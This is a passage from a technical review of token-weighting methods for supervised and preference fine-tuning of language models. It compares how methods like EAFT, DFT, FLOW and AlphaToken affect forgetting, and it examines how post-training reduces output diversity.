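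Other weights depend on the model's confidence. Researchers measure this by the probability of the target token, or by the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, which is low when the model is confident. A third group of methods compares gradients to estimate what training on a token would do to the model. Most of the research on forgetting uses SFT:

| Method | What sets the weight | Training |
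|---|---|---|
| Temporal-decay DPO | Position in the answer | Preference |
| Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) | Probability of the token | SFT |
| Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) | Probability of the token | SFT |
| Fine-tuning with pre-trained loss-oriented weighting (FLOW) | Average loss of the whole answer | SFT |
| Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) | Entropy at the token's position | SFT |
| Self-specialized teacher distillation (SSTD) | Loss of the token | SFT, then distillation |
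| AlphaToken | Gradients | SFT and DPO |

### Confident conflicts

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares text that a model wrote itself with the text in SFT datasets. In the model's own text, most tokens either had a high probability or came at positions where the model's prediction was uncertain (high entropy). The SFT data also contained many tokens that had a low probability even though entropy was low, because the model confidently predicted a different token. Diao and colleagues call these "confident conflicts". For example, a model might give "ball" a high probability where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". Many of the conflicts in their data were specific names, rare technical terms or noise. The high-entropy tokens included verbs such as "depends" and "reconstruct", which often mark a step in the reasoning.

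Two made-up positions show the difference. In a confident conflict, the model gives the target a probability of 0.01, another token 0.97, and two more 0.01 each. At an uncertain position, it gives the target and 19 other tokens 0.05 each. Under plain SFT, the token gradient derived earlier pushes the target's logit up by similar amounts, 0.99 in the conflict and 0.95 at the uncertain position. But in the conflict, nearly all the downward push, 0.97, falls on the token the model already favored, whereas at the uncertain position it is spread evenly over 19 tokens.

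Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the very large gradients that conflicts produce. In this example, however, the full logit gradient is only about 1.4 times as large at the conflict as at the uncertain position. The damage may therefore depend more on what the update overwrites than on how large the update is.

In a pilot experiment, researchers removed a token from the loss if its probability and entropy were both in the bottom 15%. This nearly eliminated the drop in general abilities, and they concluded that confident conflicts, where the model confidently expects a different token from the one in the training data, are the main cause of forgetting in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The pilot shows that these tokens matter. Showing that the model's confidence also matters would require removing an equal number of unlikely tokens from positions where the model is uncertain, and checking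 whether it still forgets as much as before.

Removing tokens can also make a model worse at the subject it is being trained on. In a related test with maths training, masking the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy preserved the model's general abilities but lowered its average maths score from 68.3 to 65.6, whereas plain SFT raised it to 69.4.

### Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning

EAFT reduces the weight of low-entropy tokens instead of removing them. Its loss is

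$$L_{\mathrm{EAFT}} = -\sum_k \tilde H_k \,\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k}), \qquad \tilde H_k = \frac{H_k}{\ln 20}$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy over the 20 likeliest tokens at position *k*, and $\ln 20$ is the largest value it can take. The weight is 1 at the uncertain position above and 0.06 in the confident conflict. Using only 20 tokens saves memory, and the result correlates at 0.999 with the entropy over the full vocabulary.

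Diao and colleagues trained three chat models for ten epochs on 19,000 maths solutions that a much larger model had written and that had the right answers. They measured general ability as the average of MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and CLUEWSC (working out what a pronoun refers to in Chinese). The table gives the change in each average, in points, from before training:

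| Training | Qwen3-4B, general | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen2.5-32B, general | Qwen2.5-32B, maths | GLM4-9B, general | GLM4-9B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −4.6 | +1.1 | −3.2 | +22.7 | −6.0 | +5.6 |
| SFT with KL penalty | −1.5 | +0.7 | −3.9 | +9.8 | −6.1 | +2.2 |
| EAFT | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.1 | +21.7 | −3.9 | +4.9 |

Qwen2.5-32B provides the best evidence because it learned a lot of maths under both methods. EAFT preserved about 96% of the maths gain and cut the loss of general ability by about two thirds, so learning less can't fully explain why the model forgot less.

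The results for the other two models are less clear. Qwen3-4B barely improved at maths, and most of its loss under SFT came from CLUEWSC, where its score fell from 85.2 to 74.5, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.6. GLM4-9B lost 12.9 points on MMLU with SFT and 9.4 with EAFT, so most of that loss remained even though EAFT gives confident conflicts little weight. All these figures may understate the usual amount of forgetting, because Diao and colleagues chose which checkpoint to test by its average over all the benchmarks, including the general ones, whereas a developer might look only at maths.

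In a test on tool use, SFT lowered Qwen3-4B's general ability by 6.3 points and EAFT lowered it by 3.6. But EAFT raised the tool-use score only from 60.5 to 60.8, while SFT raised it to 61.4. EAFT also doesn't distinguish correct confident predictions from incorrect ones. Diao and colleagues warn that it protects confident errors and is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts.

### Methods that favour likely tokens

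Several older methods use probability alone. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, set out their formulas side by side. DFT multiplies the loss of each token by the probability $p$ that the current model gives it. TALR uses the weight

$$\max\big(p^{1/\tau},\; w_{\min}\big)$$

where $\tau$ controls how fast the weight falls for unlikely tokens and $w_{\min}$ keeps it from reaching zero. Both methods treat the weight as a constant when they compute the gradient.

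*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) presents FLOW, a method that weights whole answers. FLOW computes each answer's average token loss $\ell$ under the pretrained model and gives the answer a fixed weight of $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the median of these losses. An answer with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with twice that loss gets 0.14.

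These formulas are closely related. The loss of a single token is $-\log p$, so FLOW's formula applied to one token gives $e^{(\log p)/\tau} = p^{1/\tau}$. This is TALR's weight without the minimum, and it equals DFT's weight when $\tau = 1$. FLOW differs mainly in that it weights whole answers and takes its probabilities from the frozen pretrained model.

The table shows how strongly each token-level method would push up the target's logit in the two examples, and at a third position where the model gives the target a probability of 0.9 and one other token the remaining 0.1. The TALR values are for $\tau = 2$ and a minimum too low to affect them.

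| Method | Expected token | Uncertain position | Confident conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| DFT | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| TALR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| EAFT | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

DFT almost eliminates the training signal at the uncertain position as well as at the conflict, even though the model could learn from the uncertain position without giving up a confident prediction. EAFT eliminates the signal only at the conflict and at the token the model already predicts confidently.

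### Whole answers or single tokens

Sanyal and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on maths problems and tried FLOW on whole answers and on single tokens:

| Training | Maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| SFT | 63.4 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| FLOW, whole answers | 62.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |
| FLOW, single tokens | 23.7 | 48.8 | 22.0 |

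With token weights, the model learned no maths and still lost 6.4 points in coding. Most of the weights were close to 0 or 1, and Sanyal and colleagues suspect that the tokens weighted near 0 were the ones the model needed to learn the task.

The formula makes this plausible. Most tokens are easy to predict, so the median token loss, $\tau$, is small. If the median token has a probability of 0.9, $\tau$ is about 0.105, and a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.001. Averaging over an answer avoids such extremes and lets a difficult token keep a useful weight when the rest of the answer is easy. TALR addresses the same problem with a minimum weight.

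The learning rate may account for some of FLOW's advantage over SFT. Sanyal and colleagues chose the rate that gave each method its best maths score, and FLOW's was half of SFT's. Another method, which penalizes changes to all parameters equally, also ran at the lower rate. It scored 62.9 in maths, 48.4 in general knowledge and 24.8 in coding, much closer to FLOW's scores than to SFT's. FLOW's lead over that method is a fairer estimate of what the weighting adds, though the penalty also protects old abilities.

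### Conflicting tests of DFT and TALR

Diao and colleagues also tested the methods that favour likely tokens. In the same maths experiment, the changes in points were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B, general | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen2.5-32B, general | Qwen2.5-32B, maths | GLM4-9B, general | GLM4-9B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −4.6 | +1.1 | −3.2 | +22.7 | −6.0 | +5.6 |
| FLOW | −2.0 | +0.9 | −2.4 | +21.6 | −5.2 | +5.9 |
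| DFT | −3.0 | −4.8 | −4.1 | +11.5 | −8.4 | +1.9 |
| TALR | −4.9 | −3.9 | −4.9 | +15.7 | −5.1 | +5.5 |

All three models forgot less with FLOW than with SFT. TALR made two of them forget more than SFT did, and so did DFT, even though the models usually learned less maths with these two methods than with SFT.

Liu and colleagues, who developed AlphaToken, got a very different result for TALR. They trained Gemma-3-4B on programming exercises and averaged its scores on four tests of science, common sense, general knowledge and maths. SFT lowered that average by 6.0 points, FLOW by 1.9 and TALR by 1.1. TALR also scored higher than SFT on coding, 60.4 compared with 58.8.

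Diao and colleagues may have tested a different version of TALR. Their appendix describes it as concentrating on hard tokens, but the formula that Wang and colleagues give does the reverse. The experiments also differed in that Liu and colleagues trained a pretrained model for three epochs on code, while Diao and colleagues trained chat models for ten epochs on maths.

A further comparison by Li and colleagues does little to settle the question, because it found no overall forgetting. They trained three models on maths with low-rank adapters, which add a small set of trainable parameters to a frozen model, and the average score on three general tests rose under every method. Scores did fall on one test, OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Qwen3-4B-Base dropped from 37.8 to 35.4 with DFT and to 33.6 with TALR, but only to 37.4 with ordinary training and 37.6 with EAFT.

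The model that supplies the probabilities seems to matter at least as much as the weighting formula. DFT recalculates its weights from the model being trained, so a token that becomes more likely gains weight and becomes more likely still, while an unlikely token loses weight. Wang and colleagues observed this loop when they trained a model on 10,000 medical questions with DFT. Tokens that were likely at the start became almost certain, and the probabilities of unlikely ones fell towards zero. The model's distribution also moved much further from the pretrained one, measured by KL divergence, than it did under plain SFT.

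They broke the loop by taking the same weights from the frozen pretrained model. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training on about 35,000 Python exercises. The model was already good at HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, so a drop in its score there counts as forgetting even though it was also trained on code.

| Training | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9 |
| SFT | 68.3 |
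| EAFT | 68.3 |
| TALR | 61.0 |
| DFT, weights from the current model | 60.4 |
| DFT, weights from the frozen model | 76.8 |

Freezing the source of the weights cut DFT's loss from 22.6 points to 6.1. This could also help explain why FLOW, which uses frozen weights, reduced forgetting in all these comparisons while DFT and TALR did not. EAFT lost exactly as much as SFT, so confident conflicts may do less damage in some training data than in others.

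### Giving difficult tokens more weight

Some researchers recommend the opposite weighting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, argue that a model already handles most of the ordinary wording in an answer, so training should concentrate on what it cannot yet predict. In their method, SSTD, the weight of a token is

$$w_k = (1-a) + a\,\frac{\ell_k}{\bar\ell}$$

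where $\ell_k$ is its loss under the frozen base model, $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the answer, and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has four tokens with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6. With $a = 0.5$, their weights are 0.55, 0.55, 0.6 and 2.3. The average weight is always 1, so this changes the balance between tokens but not the overall scale.

SSTD uses these weights to train a copy of the model as a teacher, adding an ordinary SFT loss and a KL penalty that keeps the teacher close to the base model. The original model, as the student, then writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. On finance, medicine and law, this kept much of the improvement from direct fine-tuning and raised the average general score by 4.8 to 5.0 points.

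That result shows that a developer can train intensively on difficult tokens without much forgetting if something else limits the damage. The KL penalty and the training on the student's own text may both protect general abilities, so emphasizing difficult tokens could still be harmful by itself. Like probability, a token's loss can't distinguish between missing knowledge and a conflict with a firm belief.

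### AlphaToken's two scores

AlphaToken, the gradient-based method described earlier, gives each token a score for learning and a score for retention. It applies to DPO as well as SFT.

The learning score is the inner product of a token's gradient and the average gradient on 32 held-out examples of the new task. The retention score uses Fisher information instead of examples of old abilities. For both scores, a higher value means that training on the token should help more.

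Each token's score has two parts. The direct part covers the token's own loss, and the causal part estimates how the token, as context, affects what the model learns from up to 32 later tokens. For instance, a wrong digit in a calculation can matter less through its own loss than through its effect on the lines that follow.

Liu and colleagues add each token's learning score to 1.5 times its retention score and train only on the half of each batch with the highest totals. A token with a learning score of 0.5 and a retention score of −0.4 gets a total of −0.1. It ranks below a token that scores 0.1 on both, which gets 0.25, even though the first token would teach the model more about the new task.

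Training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the method's results. In an SFT experiment with Gemma-3-4B, Liu and colleagues also trained on a random half of the tokens and on the lowest-scoring half. Compared with training on the highest-scoring half, the average of the coding and general scores was 7.4 points lower with the random half and 13.6 points lower with the lowest-scoring half.

### Token selection in DPO

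For the preference experiments, Liu and colleagues first taught three models to chat and then trained them on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 preference pairs. They compared AlphaToken with ordinary DPO and three other methods that select or reweight tokens. ConfPO uses the model's confidence, SePO selects the parts of an answer that seem most informative about the preference, and TI-DPO estimates the importance of each token. The general score averages the same four tests, and the preference score averages the win rates on two benchmarks scored by automatic judges.

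| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, general | Llama-3.2-3B, preference | Gemma-3-4B, general | Gemma-3-4B, preference | Qwen-3.5-9B, general | Qwen-3.5-9B, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41.9 | 3.1 | 45.1 | 8.6 | 62.5 | 14.1 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 11.1 | 43.6 | 20.9 | 60.8 | 32.1 |
| ConfPO | 40.5 | 15.1 | 44.3 | 26.7 | 61.5 | 33.8 |
| SePO | 38.6 | 15.9 | 42.7 | 26.6 | 60.2 | 34.0 |
| TI-DPO | 40.9 | 13.9 | 44.3 | 25.0 | 61.6 | 32.3 |
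| AlphaToken | 41.4 | 17.6 | 44.4 | 29.6 | 62.3 | 36.7 |

DPO lowered each model's general ability score by about 1.7 points, and AlphaToken reduced that loss to between 0.2 and 0.7 points. The general scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the small differences between AlphaToken, TI-DPO and ConfPO on Gemma-3-4B are weak evidence that one causes less forgetting than another. SePO improved preference scores but made every model forget more than ordinary DPO did, so selecting tokens by how much they help a model learn preferences can increase the loss of general ability.

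An ablation on Gemma-3-4B separates the two scores:

| Tokens used for training | General | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 45.14 | 8.59 |
| All (ordinary DPO) | 43.55 | 20.94 |
| Best half by both scores | 44.42 | 29.63 |
| Best half by learning score alone | 42.73 | 31.06 |
| Best half by retention score alone | 45.08 | 23.40 |

Dropping the retention score raised the preference average from 29.63 to 31.06 but cut general ability from 44.42 to 42.73, lower than with ordinary DPO. Training on the tokens that improve preference scores fastest therefore does more damage to general ability than training on some others.

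When the method used only the retention score, the model lost almost no general ability and still learned preferences better than it did with ordinary DPO. This suggests that many tokens in ordinary DPO damage general abilities without helping the model learn preferences. However, Liu and colleagues ran this ablation on only one model. Their method also selects tokens by gradient, so the result doesn't establish that the harmful tokens are confident conflicts.

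None of these methods weights tokens by position, so the comparison can't show whether temporal decay would also reduce the loss of general abilities. A fair test would use temporal decay to train on the same preference pairs, then measure the same abilities at an equal preference score.

### From SFT to preferred and rejected answers

The findings from SFT should carry over best to the preferred answer in a pair. DPO pushes up that answer's tokens as SFT would, with the push multiplied by one factor for the whole pair. A confident conflict in a preferred answer therefore pushes down an established prediction, as it would in SFT.

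DPO reverses the direction of the update for tokens in a rejected answer. In the earlier conflict, the target has a probability of 0.01 and the model's top prediction has 0.97. Before the pair's factor is applied, DPO pushes the target's logit down by 0.99 and the top prediction's logit up by 0.97. This strengthens the established prediction, so the kind of token that looks most dangerous in SFT may do little harm to existing knowledge when it is in a rejected answer, though it can still make the model overconfident.

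In rejected answers, the tokens that the model expects may do more damage than the ones it doesn't. An example is a correct calculation in a rude reply. If such a token has a probability of 0.97, the downward push on its logit is only 0.03 at first, but it grows to 0.5 when the probability falls to 0.5, and to 0.9 when it falls to 0.1. This is the opposite of SFT, where the push shrinks as the model learns a token. Only the pair's factor, which shrinks as the model separates the two answers, limits this growth.

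The same weights would therefore affect preferred and rejected tokens differently. Multiplying by the token's probability, as DFT does, would make the push on a rejected token fade again once the token became unlikely. At a probability of 0.1, the push would be 0.09 instead of 0.9. EAFT's weight would start small for a rejected token that the model predicts with confidence, and grow if its predictions became less certain. These are predictions from the formulas, and testing them would require applying each weighting to only preferred or only rejected tokens. The closest existing evidence is an ablation in which Liu and colleagues used a single cut-off for preferred and rejected tokens instead of one for each. The preference average fell from 29.63 to 28.29, and general ability fell slightly, from 44.42 to 44.05.

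Diao and colleagues found few confident conflicts in text the model had written itself, so preference pairs made from a model's own answers should contain fewer of them than pairs written by people or other models. In GRPO the model writes all the answers, so a token with a probability of 0.01 appears only about once in a hundred draws at that position.

Preference fine-tuning also often has to change confident behavior. For example, a model that readily answers a dangerous request must learn to start with a refusal, which is itself a confident conflict. A weighting like EAFT's would protect the habit of answering such requests along with the model's general knowledge.

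## Does preference training make text less varied, and at which tokens?

Preference training usually makes text less varied, although supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often removes more variety than the preference stage that follows it. In recent models, answers lose more variety in content than in wording, and the choice of next token narrows most at the start of an answer. In reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, changing the weights of a small share of tokens has kept entropy higher. No published experiment seems to have changed only the token weights in preference fine-tuning and then measured diversity.

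### Diversity after each stage of training

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classical two-stage method with a reward model. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. When they instead used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, summaries of different posts did not become more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the loss of variety across posts.

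They also tried a larger KL penalty, which lowered both quality and diversity even though it should hold the model closer to the SFT model and its variety. The formula for the ideal optimum therefore doesn't reliably predict what a real training run does.

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 models on 15 tasks, and measured the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

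| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed more than a third of Instruct's remaining variety, but only about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Think was trained on answers from just two other models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and regained variety when its developers trained it on answers from more sources. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, while Think solved 93%.

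In other models, SFT and DPO account for different shares of the lost variety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took ten answers to each of 200 questions from successive versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, and grouped answers with similar wording. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally.

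Some variety is lost because the model gives fewer wrong answers, which is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. About 60% of the narrowing remained in maths and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, but less than 10% on HumanEval's programming problems. The remaining narrowing makes sampling several answers less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical.

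### Wording, content and viewpoint

In Olmo 3, training made responses less varied in content but not in wording. On story prompts, the score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judges preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning, however, made the wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, as Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF.

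Different companies' models may also be converging in content. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) followed two training pipelines and found that preference optimization made the models' outputs more similar in meaning. Differences in textual form, many of which had become pronounced during SFT, grew in some respects and shrank in others.

Variety of viewpoint is harder to measure. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested questions of value, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning. According to a separate classifier, pairs of Think's answers still contradicted each other on balance, but pairs of Instruct's answers no longer did. However, contradictory answers can reflect either a range of opinions or inconsistency, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which opinions had disappeared.

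*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) provides indirect evidence about the range of human answers that a model covers. It reports that DPO made human-written answers less likely under the model in every setting, even though people had written both answers in each training pair. Some of that probability may have moved to other sensible answers, so the drop does not directly measure lost opinions.

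### The branching factor along an answer

To find where in an answer the narrowing happens, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. For an answer of $N$ tokens it is

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} H_k\Big)$$

where $H_k$ is the average entropy of the next-token distribution at position *k*. A model that always chooses evenly among four tokens has a branching factor of 4, and one that is always certain has a branching factor of 1.

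In Llama and other model families, aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was often widest at the start of the output, where in one case the factor fell from 12 to 1.2, so an aligned model may have little more than one likely way to begin.

The branching factor also tends to decline as an answer gets longer, in both base and aligned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. They conclude that the decline comes mostly from the model conditioning on its own text, while alignment lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

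Yang and colleagues then tested whether an aligned model's words could narrow a base model's choices. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote the answers, but whenever it was unsure of the next word, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. They infer that the base model already contains predictable continuations, and that alignment mainly steers it towards them with stock words such as "Sure". A test with openings from human-written answers would show whether the effect depends on the aligned model's wording or occurs with any clear opening.

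Small changes in the branching factor compound over an answer. When Yang and colleagues had one set of publicly released checkpoints write stories, the factor was 4.05 before SFT, 2.35 after it and 2.17 after DPO. A factor of 2.35 gives effectively about 5,100 ways to write the next ten tokens, and 2.17 gives about 2,300. In OLMo-2, an earlier Olmo family, SFT lowered the factor more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter model (42% and 21%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter one (15% and 26%). However, two paraphrases count as different branches, so the branching factor can't separate variety of wording from variety of content.

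### Training only on forking tokens

The choices are spread unevenly across tokens, which an average doesn't show. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition maths. At half of the positions the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. Typical tokens at these high-entropy positions were "however", "suppose" and "because". Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens because they can send the reasoning in a new direction.

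They then trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, and rewarded correct answers. One version used every token. The other gave a weight of one to the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and zero to the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks:

| Base model | All tokens | Forking tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
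| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on forking tokens also kept the model's overall entropy higher. Training on the top 10% of tokens left entropy lower than training on the top 20%, so updating on fewer tokens doesn't fully explain the effect. Training on the other 80% substantially lowered both entropy and accuracy.

The positions with the highest entropy before training, the forks, tended to gain the most entropy, although one might expect updates there to reduce it. Correct solutions can follow many routes, so a reward for correctness need not favour one of them. A preference for a certain tone or format might favour one, so the same weighting may not preserve variety in preference fine-tuning.

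### The tokens behind entropy collapse

Without such measures, reinforcement learning often drives entropy close to zero. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models on maths and code without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the rise in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ followed the curve $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, where $a$ and $b$ depended on the model and data, so accuracy could rise only if entropy fell.

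Their analysis shows that entropy falls when the tokens a model already considers likely also have high advantages. They score each token by

$$c_k = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_k) - \overline{\log \pi_\theta}\big)\,\big(A_k - \bar A\big)$$

where $A_k$ is the token's advantage and the bars denote averages over the batch. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.4 and the average advantage is 0. A token that the model is certain of, in an answer with an advantage of 1, scores 0.4. A token with a probability of 0.01, in an answer with an advantage of −1, scores 4.2. Training would make the first token likelier still and the second even rarer, and both changes narrow the distribution. Because a log-probability can't exceed zero but can be very negative, the extreme scores should come mostly from unlikely tokens in bad answers.

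Few tokens have such scores. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues developed two ways to restrain these tokens. Clip-Cov removes a random selection of high-scoring tokens from the update, about one token in 5,000. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens but adds a KL penalty to them, which holds them near their probabilities at the time the model generated the answers. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was:

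| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. An ordinary KL penalty on all tokens also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy, so the choice of tokens mattered as well as the penalty itself.

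GRPO's clipping rule implicitly weights tokens by dropping a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the direction that training favours. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) proves that, with random rewards, clipping tokens with negative advantages raises entropy and clipping tokens with positive advantages lowers it. In its maths training experiments, adjusting the two clipping limits prevented entropy collapse.

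*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that those with higher entropy were not always more accurate. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still solved 71% of the problems in a maths benchmark. Late in training, the accuracy of a run with Clip-Cov on the same benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

None of these experiments shows that the models' answers kept more variety of content. Token entropy doesn't always reflect how varied the content is, as the Olmo 3 stories show.

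### Raters who prefer familiar text

Annotators' preferences can also make text less varied. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This tendency is called typicality bias.

Its effect follows from the exact solution for training with a KL penalty. Suppose the reward is the answer's real quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The optimum becomes

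$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is three times as likely as the other before training. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 2, so that answer becomes nine times as likely. The model's output becomes less varied with no difference in quality to justify it, and this would happen even with equal weights on all tokens. Collecting more comparisons from the same kind of raters would only measure the bias more precisely.

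Particular examples in the training data can have a similar effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Choosing different pairs

If the preferences cause the narrowing, training on different pairs should reduce it without any change to the loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) with a method called DivPO. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. DivPO pairs the most unusual of the good answers with the most common of the bad ones, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst. It then applies the standard DPO loss.

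In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. Before training, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Every answer in the right format counted as equally good, so DivPO could teach the model to prefer rare answers to common ones. Diversity is the number of distinct entries divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. In the online versions, the model kept generating new answers during training and learned from them.

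| Training | Diversity | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The small drop in diversity after DPO is misleading because the untrained model gave less than half as many valid answers as the DPO model, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. Out of 10,000 attempts, the untrained model produced about 1,100 distinct entries per attribute, while the DPO model produced about 2,000. Online DPO did reduce variety, to about 850 distinct entries. The comparison between DPO and DivPO is fair because nearly all their answers were valid. It shows that the choice of pairs can more than double diversity with the same loss and equal token weights.

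When quality varied, DivPO's extra variety came with a lower reward score. In a test that asked for five story keywords, one DivPO setting produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. When the untrained model turned the keywords into full stories, those based on DivPO's keywords contained only about 15% more distinct words.

### Forgotten or suppressed?

If a prompt can bring the variety back, training has suppressed it rather than removed it. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, the user asks the model for several answers and their probabilities in one reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A program then picks one joke according to the stated probabilities. The method needs no training, so the model must still be able to produce every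 joke in the list.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when prompts called for an even random choice, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the right distribution. For some prompts, the favoured option's logit was more than 14 above its rival's, which makes that option over a million times as likely. Doubling the sampling temperature flattens the probabilities, but the favoured option would still be about 1,100 times as likely. Ordinary sampling can therefore fail to produce variety even when the model still has the relevant knowledge.

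Karouzos and colleagues argue that the collapse is in the weights and that developers can't fix it at inference time alone. Their test was narrower than this claim. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, diversity did not recover. That rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but not recovery through a different prompt.

Verbalized Sampling doesn't prove that all the original variety survives, either. A model writing a list can see its earlier items and avoid repeating them, which is easier than producing varied answers in separate conversations. The probabilities it states may also differ from the base model's. A stricter test would check whether the base model's rare answers reappear, and how often.

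### No direct test of token weights

Researchers have proposed many token weights for preference fine-tuning, but usually for other purposes. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) uses them to reduce DPO's bias towards long answers. *GAW-PO* (2026) lowers the weight of tokens in the rejected answer when penalising them seems likely to interfere with preferred behaviour. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights tokens by how much attention a model gives them when judging the two answers, and reports better scores on three benchmarks of answer quality.

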